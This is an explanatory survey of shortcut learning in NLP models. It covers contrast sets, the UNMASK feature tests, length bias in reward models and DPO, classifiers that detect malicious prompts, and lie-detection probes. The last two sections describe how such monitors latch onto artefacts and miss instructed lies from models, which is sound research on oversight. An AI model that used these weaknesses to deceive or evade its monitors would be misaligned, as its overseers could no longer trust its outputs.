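A contrast set is a small group of test examples made by slightly altering one original, usually so that the correct label changes. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) presents such sets for ten datasets, written by researchers who mostly took one to three minutes per example. In a task about the order of events, they changed "once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" to "before she was picked", which reverses the order. The edits are small so that any artefacts in the original stay in place. A model that relies on those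 artefacts will tend to repeat its old answer and be wrong.

Models scored between 4.6 and 25.7 points lower on the edited examples than on the originals. BERT's accuracy on IMDb film reviews fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, while people scored 94.3% on a sample of the original reviews and 93.9% on the edited versions. On the Quoref benchmark, people's scores fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so some of the edited questions were probably harder.

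Failure on a contrast set shows that the model missed an edit that mattered, but it doesn't show which unchanged feature the model followed instead. Success proves less, because a handful of edits can't cover every nearby example. For this reason, Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power".

### Edits that keep the correct label

To test whether a model uses a particular feature, one can remove the feature from an input without changing the correct label. Cutting the source tag out of a horse photograph is one such counterfactual edit. If the prediction changes, either the feature or something else that the edit altered must have influenced it.

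For images, a program can also search for a small, meaningful change that alters the model's decision, without anyone naming a feature first. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) illustrates this with portraits of smiling and non-smiling people. In one result the mouth changes into a smile, while in another the mouth stays the same and a watermark becomes more opaque. The second result suggests that the classifier uses the watermark.

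Text is harder to edit cleanly, because a language model asked to change one property often changes others too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, measured the consequences for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. They wanted the average effect of a property on the score R:

effect = E[ R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0)) ]

Y(1) is a text with the property, and Y(0) is the same text without it. In one test, the property was starting with a vowel, which shouldn't matter. The researchers added typos only to film reviews that started with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to reverse this property.

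GPT-4o also corrected typos when it rewrote a review. One misspelt review scored −7.6 originally and −5.6 after the rewrite, so starting with a vowel seemed to lower the score by two points. Reber and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to start with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites, neither of which has typos, gives the correct effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, the error from a single rewrite grew with the number of typos, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero.

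The correction works if rewriting has, on average, the same side effects in both directions, and if those side effects don't change how much the property matters. It would fail, for example, if the language model lengthened answers when making them polite and shortened them when making them rude.

### How UNMASK tests a feature

*UNMASK*, by Chidaksh Ravuru and Shashank Srivastava, covers the whole route from finding a correlation to testing whether a model uses it. For MultiNLI, the procedure was:

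1. GPT-4o read 5,000 training pairs in small batches, without their labels, and proposed surface patterns. It wrote each one as a true-or-false rule that a program can run.
2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the rules against examples. Removing faulty and duplicate rules reduced 625 candidates to 172.
3. Statistical tests on two separate parts of the data, followed by a ranking, left ten features that correlate with a label.
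4. The counter-evidence test checked whether the model's errors lean towards that label.
5. GPT-4o edited pairs to remove the feature but keep the label. The rule confirmed that the feature was gone, and Qwen3-32B labelled the new pair without being told the expected answer. Rejected edits went back to GPT-4o with feedback.
6. The researchers compared the model's predictions before and after the edit.

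For pair j and the feature's usual label y_k, the change in predicted probability is

Δp_j = p(y_k | edited pair) − p(y_k | original pair)

A paired t-test then compares the average change with its standard error:

t = mean(Δp) / (s / √n)

where s is the standard deviation of the changes and n the number of pairs. The researchers counted a feature as used if the probability fell by more than 3 points on average and the result was significant at the 0.01 level.

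The table gives the average change over three training runs. The figures appear to be for BERT, because RoBERTa's changes were below 3 points for the features confirmed only for BERT.

| Feature | Usual label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Change in points | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Shared words exceed half of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | Both |
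| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | Both |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
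| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Neither |

Nine of the ten features were confirmed for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The data are too thin to support Ravuru and Srivastava's conclusion that neither model uses the last feature, which has the highest odds ratio. Its average change of −7.4 points is almost the same as the −7.9 for negation, which 421 pairs were enough to confirm. Ravuru and Srivastava estimate that the test, with only 27 pairs, had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of this size, and the chance would be even lower at the 0.01 level. An 80% chance would have required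 around 120 pairs. It is safer to conclude that nobody yet knows whether BERT uses this feature.

The paper also calls RoBERTa "immune" to the three features confirmed only for BERT. This claim is convincing for the first feature, where 78 edits had almost no average effect on RoBERTa (t = −0.11). For the other two, t was −1.67 and −1.38, so a modest effect is still possible. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found that pretraining helps models learn from the minority of training examples that break a pattern, unless there are too few of them. RoBERTa's more extensive pretraining may be one reason for any difference from BERT.

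### What else did the edits change?

One of *UNMASK*'s examples has a premise about temples in Nepal, some of which take the pagoda form. The original hypothesis says that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples may take this form because no one knows the style. The edited version says they "cannot" take it because the style is "unknown". The edit removes four of the ten features at once, so a change in the prediction can't be attributed to any one of them.

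Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge this and treat each result as an upper limit on the feature's own effect. But the effect could also be larger than measured. The rule for negation lists "can't" but not "cannot", so it counts the edited hypothesis as free of negation even though "cannot" is still there. A model that relies on negation in general could still use that word.

The edits can also change the correct label. A reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that the label was still correct for 45 of 50 in language inference and 49 of 50 in CivilComments, the dataset of toxic comments. The five failures in language inference were borderline cases, such as softening "never" to "rarely", but the measured effects are small enough for such failures to matter. If 10% of the edits turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, even a perfect model's probability of contradiction would fall by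 10 points on average, more than the fall measured for negation.

A third problem is that the edited pairs came from the models' training data. A model may be more confident about a sentence it was trained on, so any rewording could lower the probability a little. Comparing two rewrites, as Reber and colleagues do, would help separate this effect from the effect of the feature.

Both models received the same edits, so the RoBERTa results provide a partial check. If changed labels or unfamiliar wording had caused BERT's response to "there is" followed by "no", RoBERTa should have responded too, but it didn't. BERT's reliance on this feature is therefore the better explanation. The audit included only five edits per feature, which is too few to rule out label changes for each of the other features.

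On CivilComments, the effects were too large for a few bad edits to explain. Removing a feature lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24 to 67 percentage points, and the test confirmed that both models used all ten features. Seven of the features concern identity or social issues, such as words for religions or sexual orientations. A stricter test, which removed one feature and kept the others, still confirmed nine of the ten for BERT, all except interjections.

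### Do sentiment models ignore sentiment words?

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the procedure on two sets of film reviews, IMDb and the shorter SST-2. It selected groups of words such as "superb" and "excellent", or "stupid" and "terrible". Thirteen groups had enough examples to test on BERT, and the tests confirmed none of them. The average change was −0.7 points on IMDb and −0.3 on SST-2.

The paper takes this as a sign that the test works, because sentiment words are part of what the task measures. It also says that the models have learned to ignore these correlations, which doesn't follow. The edit has to keep the review's sentiment, so a positive review that loses "superb" must still express praise in other words, and the model can use those. IMDb reviews average 231 tokens, so they usually contain plenty of such words. Even a model that only counted positive and negative words might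 barely change its prediction.

Reversing the film mark in a review changed far more predictions than deleting it, so the type of edit matters a lot. There is also some direct evidence that models use sentiment words. Haraguchi and colleagues found that "worst" and "excellent" were triggers for a RoBERTa model trained on tweets. When Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions in BERT's internal representation linked to eight of the sentiment features, accuracy on IMDb fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. Erasing directions is crude and may remove other information too, but the drop would be hard to explain if the model ignored such words.

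The thirteen negative results show that BERT does not need particular sentiment words when others are available. A better test of whether "superb" misleads BERT would be to add "hardly superb" to negative reviews and see whether the predictions become more positive.

The edits can show that a model uses a feature, but whether the model should use it depends on how "spurious" is defined. The largest effect on CivilComments, 67 points, came from derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults are as closely tied to toxicity as praise is to a good review, so this feature is arguably part of the task.

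### Retraining as a further check

If a model relies on a shortcut, training it to rely on the feature less should improve its accuracy on examples where the feature points to the wrong label. Ravuru and Srivastava tried several ways of doing this with the features they had found. For language inference, the best was a product of experts, in which a small model predicts the label from the features alone and the main model learns less from the examples the small model predicts well. Their version also gave more weight to rare combinations of feature and label. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's rose by 4.1 points, while accuracy on MultiNLI hardly changed.

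For CivilComments, the best method retrained only the network's last layer, using groups of equal size for each combination of feature and label. This raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier study had reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. With single words ranked by PMI and passed through the same statistical filter, it was 68.2%. The words PMI ranked highest were all insults, whereas GPT-4o's rules included six of the eight identities that define the groups.

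These gains are evidence that the features mattered, but the training method also mattered. Retraining the last layer did not improve performance on HANS, and the method that worked best on HANS reached only 64.7% on CivilComments. With an ordinary product of experts, the PMI words did better on CivilComments (69.3%) than *UNMASK*'s features (66.0%). A poor result after retraining therefore doesn't show that a model wasn't using the features.

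Retraining also gives little evidence about whether the editing experiment is worth the effort. Using only the nine features that passed the stricter test gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.8%, compared with 70.7% for all ten, but results varied by more than this difference between training runs.

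## What artefacts occur in data for reward models and safety detectors?

Reward models and safety detectors learn from labelled examples, so they can pick up artefacts just as NLI models do. A chatbot trained with a reward model can inherit that model's shortcuts. Developers use safety detectors to catch kinds of input or output that may be missing from the detectors' training data, and shortcuts are least likely to work on those kinds.

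### Preference pairs and reward models

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label that records which answer an annotator preferred. A reward model gives each answer a score, r, and learns to score the preferred answers higher. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, describe the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into a probability:

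P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being chosen, and a lead of 2 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 88%. Developers then train a chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot on the pairs with a similar formula. Either way, any property that differs between the two answers can help predict the choice.

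The best-known artefact is length. Wang, Donoway and Murfet cite earlier research in which the longer answer was preferred in 56–63% of pairs across open datasets. This correlation is weak compared with those in SNLI, but reward models exaggerate it. The benchmark RM-Bench measures this effect with right and wrong answers that are each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. The right answer has the more elaborate style in "Easy" pairs, the styles match in "Normal" pairs, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in "Hard" pairs.

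Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained a reward model based on Google's Gemma 2 9B on a public preference dataset. The model chose correctly on 87.6% of Easy pairs, 70.6% of Normal pairs and 42.4% of Hard pairs, where guessing would give 50%. All three groups contain the same questions, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the gap, though a short rewrite may have lost some useful detail.

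They then retrained the model, reweighting each training pair based on its estimated effect on the three groups. Accuracy rose to 56.6% on Hard pairs and fell to 73.6% on Easy ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The new weights also made accuracy collapse on safety-related prompts that a chatbot should answer rather than refuse. The researchers traced most of this drop to a small class of training pairs.

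*UNMASK* applies its search for surface features to RewardBench 2, another benchmark for reward models. In the safety subset, the strongest feature was an apologetic refusal, with an odds ratio of 161 and a precision of 1.00. (The precision is probably rounded, since a precision of exactly 1 would normally make the odds ratio infinite.) In the "Focus" subset, nine of the top ten features did not involve particular words, and length and formatting were mostly associated with the rejected answer. Markdown headers mattered in the factual subset, and a teacher-like opening mattered in the mathematical subset. None of the 95 candidate features was significant in the subset on following precise instructions.

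These are correlations in test data, and *UNMASK* did not check whether any reward model uses them. The 161 probably reflects the task, because the better answer to a harmful request is often a refusal, much as the true answer in TruthfulQA is often a denial. A reward model that just gave apologies high scores could do well on such a subset. Prompts where refusing is the wrong answer, which RM-Bench includes, would expose such a model.

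### How preference training picks up length

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, work out when DPO gives weight to a spurious feature. For each pair, let c be the preferred answer's quality minus the rejected answer's, and s the same difference for a spurious feature such as length. They assume that the model scores answers by a weighted sum of features and that score differences are small. With one feature of each kind, the weight on the spurious feature is then

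w_s = (2/β) · ( E[c²]·E[s] − E[cs]·E[c] ) / ( E[c²]·E[s²] − E[cs]² )

E[…] is an average over the pairs, and β controls how strongly training keeps the chatbot close to its starting point. Spurious weight has two sources in the formula. Preferred answers are longer on average (E[s] isn't zero), and length differences go together with quality differences (E[cs] isn't zero). Both are properties of the data's source, so adding more pairs from the same source makes the estimate of w_s more precise but doesn't remove the spurious weight.

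Moya and colleagues conclude that w_s is "generically" nonzero, but it is zero in one important case. Suppose c and s are each +1 or −1, the better answer wins 80% of the time, and the longer one wins 60% of the time. If c and s are independent, length gets 22% as much weight as quality. If longer answers win only because better answers tend to be longer, the two terms in the numerator of w_s cancel and length gets no weight. The longer answer wins equally often in both cases, so that figure alone isn't enough to predict whether training will produce a length bias. A real model can't measure quality perfectly, though, so it would probably give length some weight in the second case too.

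Their remedy, tie training, adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in the spurious feature, with the "preferred" answer chosen at random. These ties favour neither long nor short answers, so they add nothing to the numerator's sums of s and cs. But they increase the sum of s², which penalises the model for relying on length. In the first example above, adding one tie per ordinary pair halves the weight on length and barely changes the weight on quality.

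In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) show that the effect of a tie on the model during training is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the difference between the model's current scores for the two answers. A tie therefore has no effect if the model already scores both answers equally. They recommend training without ties first, then adding the ties with the largest score differences.

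The researchers tested this on a small Llama model that had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined the better hotel, apart from some noise. Seven other details, such as the building's age, correlated with the better hotel in training, but these correlations were reversed in the test. The model was right 92.1% of the time with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. In a second task, the researchers added emojis mostly to the safer of two answers, and the model scored 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

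In both tasks the researchers had planted the artefact, so they knew how to change it without changing the quality. With ordinary preference data, they might not know how to do this. In the discussion of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the first paper, a reply concedes that the method can't improve on the judgement that two answers are equally good. If careful annotators share a bias, ties based on their judgements will keep it.

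### Can removing one bias strengthen another?

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token in the answer. Compared with no penalty, the strongest penalty reduced average length from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, and didn't change multiple-choice accuracy. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also predicted correctness less well, with the AUC falling from 0.72 to 0.65.

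Training without the penalty caused none of these changes, so the penalty was responsible. Lamparth and colleagues explain that reward models tend to score hedging poorly, so a model trained to be brief drops its hedges and sounds more certain. This is plausible, but some of the accuracy loss may instead occur because shorter answers leave out reasoning that the model needs to reach the right answer.

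They also re-tested a published method that adjusts reward scores for length. Across five reward models, it cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 on one set of prompts, when answers to different prompts were pooled. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five models now preferred shorter answers, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before the adjustment. The pooled figure hid this overcorrection, which matters because a chatbot learns by comparing answers to the same prompt.

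More generally, they prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias to another feature or overcorrects. This holds even if the true quality of every answer is known, because training leads the chatbot to write answers that differ from those in the set. They recommend training a chatbot on the corrected reward, or using that reward to select among its answers, and then measuring several features besides the target. None of the 30 mitigation papers they surveyed reported enough to rule out a shift.

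### Is length irrelevant to quality?

Length is often partly informative about an answer's quality. Adding a missing step to a proof makes it longer and better, whereas padding only makes it longer. Longer answers usually win in open preference data but tend to lose in RewardBench 2's Focus subset, so even the direction of the correlation varies. On the causal view, length itself doesn't make an answer good, but shortening an answer usually changes its content too.

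A reward model that uses length as a sign of quality may rank ordinary answers well. But once a developer trains a chatbot to maximise the reward model's score, the chatbot can add words without adding content. The training then breaks the correlation between length and quality, even if the prompts stay the same. Training the reward model on pairs of answers with the same content but different amounts of padding targets the problem more precisely than a flat penalty for length, which also punishes useful detail.

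### Detectors of malicious prompts

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) studied classifiers that flag prompts meant to make a language model misbehave. The training data combined 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, six contained only malicious prompts, five only harmless ones, and six both. One of the harmless datasets consists of emails from the company Enron, so a classifier can label them correctly by recognising Enron emails, without having learned anything about attacks. The COVID-19 X-rays from separate collections had the same problem.

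The main classifier was a linear probe, a logistic regression on the internal activations of a language model, here Llama 3.1 8B. In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing, its AUC was 0.996. Fomin then used leave-one-dataset-out testing:

1. Set aside one dataset completely.
2. Train the classifier on all the others.
3. Test it on the dataset that was set aside.
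4. Repeat this for every dataset and pool the predictions.

The AUC fell to 0.912. It fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points with three other language models. The effect varied widely by dataset. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one mixed dataset and only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another.

Fomin trained a second classifier to predict from the activations which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the raw activations and 96.6% of the time using the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a long list of mostly inactive features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. The activations therefore contain the information needed for a shortcut, though this doesn't show that the malicious-prompt classifier uses it.

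Fomin therefore measured how much each feature's weight depends on any one dataset. If w_j is the weight of feature j after training on all the data, and w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight without dataset i, the feature's retention is

r_j = min over i of ( w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w_j )

A retention near 1 means no single dataset matters much to the weight. A negative value means leaving out some dataset reverses the weight's sign. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when one dataset was left out. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 had a retention below 0.5, and Fomin calls these shortcuts. The cut-off is arbitrary, and the share of the 50 features that fall below it ranges from 14% to 56% for cut-offs between 0.3 and 0.7.

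Low retention can also occur without an artefact. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a feature that correctly detects that attack will lose its weight when that dataset is left out. Weight can also shift between two features that carry similar information without changing the predictions.

### Does a drop on an unseen dataset show an artefact?

Shortcuts don't necessarily cause the gap, and Fomin doesn't claim that they do. Removing the 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best predict the dataset lowered accuracy on unseen datasets by 1.75 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. Accuracy should have improved if those 16 directions had carried only shortcuts, so they probably also carry information about whether a prompt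 is malicious.

Single-class datasets can't be the whole explanation either, because accuracy on five of the mixed datasets was still 12.5 points lower when the dataset was left out of training.

Unfamiliar content probably explains some of the drop. Accuracy on the two datasets of openly harmful requests was 71.1% when Fomin left out one at a time and 44.6% when both were left out, which suggests that the classifier needs such examples to recognise these requests. The datasets may also differ in what counts as malicious, as the two hospitals differed in what counted as pneumonia.

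The pooled AUC compares scores from 17 separately trained classifiers. Fomin reports that the best threshold for calling a prompt malicious varied widely between them, so the pooled AUC could fall even if each classifier ranked its own test prompts well.

A more decisive experiment would vary only how the two classes are split between sources, as Zech and colleagues did for pneumonia. For malicious prompts, this would require sources that each contain both classes. Until someone does this, leave-one-dataset-out testing gives the better estimate of how a detector will perform on new data, whatever causes the drop.

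### Lie-detection probes

Some researchers train probes to detect from a language model's activations whether it is lying. To get examples of lies, they often use the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, to tell the model to lie. The system prompt then reveals the label, so a probe can learn to recognise the instruction instead of the lie.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 answers from three language models. Each model answered 1,486 factual questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once as a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if the character would believe it.

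The system prompt predicts the label perfectly here too, so they made a second version of the data in which both answers follow the character's prompt. They also built three test sets in which truth goes against a property that may accompany it in training data:

- **Likelihood:** a game awards points for wrong answers, which makes the wrong answer the more likely one.
- **Persona belief:** the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, but its answer doesn't have to agree with her.
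- **Compliance:** the instructions require square brackets, and the true answer appears in round ones while the false answer follows the rule.

The table gives the AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B. Values below 0.5 mean the probe mostly ranks false answers above true ones. The first nine rows are eight earlier probes and von Klinski and colleagues' adaptation of the first of these probes to chats.

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
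|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Facts after "honest" or "untruthful" instructions | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Facts after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Role-plays with a reason to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
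| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every earlier probe failed at least one test, and all but one ranked the answers mostly backwards on compliance. The "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33 when both answers followed the same character's prompt. The drop can't be due to inserting answers that the model wouldn't have given in that setting, because the probe scored 0.99 when both answers followed the ordinary assistant prompt.

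The new probe learned from simple facts, such as which country a city is in, and from questions where the system prompt calls for the wrong answer. For example, the prompt says always to answer "No", the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O, and "Yes" is still labelled "honest". These are counter-evidence examples for both compliance and likelihood. Leaving them out lowered the compliance score to about 0.1. The 0.98 on the characters' answers is more impressive than the perfect scores, because those came from tests that resemble the training data.

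The three test sets don't cover every shortcut a probe can learn. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three but 0.17 when true and false answers followed the same character's prompt, so it must have relied on some other property. On compliance, the probe trained on honest and dishonest answers to the same prompt scored 0.03 with Llama but 0.99 with Gemma 3. The same training data can therefore produce a shortcut in one model and not in another.

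Whether these are failures depends partly on the definition of a lie. A probe that follows the character's beliefs might be right if lying means contradicting the beliefs the model is currently expressing. Von Klinski and colleagues chose their definition because users see the same falsehood either way. A probe that responds to the shape of a bracket is a failure under either definition.

### Taste, sources and elicitation

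The bias toward long and formatted answers comes at least partly from the preferences of the people or models that choose between answers. In the malicious-prompt data, source and label are linked because the data merges collections that each contain only one class. In the lie-detection data, the link comes from using different instructions to elicit honest and dishonest answers. The apologetic refusals instead follow from a rule about which requests a chatbot should refuse.

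An artefact's origin affects how easily a developer can find it. Raters' taste produces weak correlations with many exceptions. If the longer answer wins 60% of the time, a test set of 1,000 pairs contains about 400 in which the shorter one wins, enough to measure whether the model does worse on them. A single-class dataset or a system prompt that reveals the label produces a correlation with no exceptions, so the developer has to create some by collecting harmless prompts in the style of the malicious ones or putting true and false answers after the same instructions.
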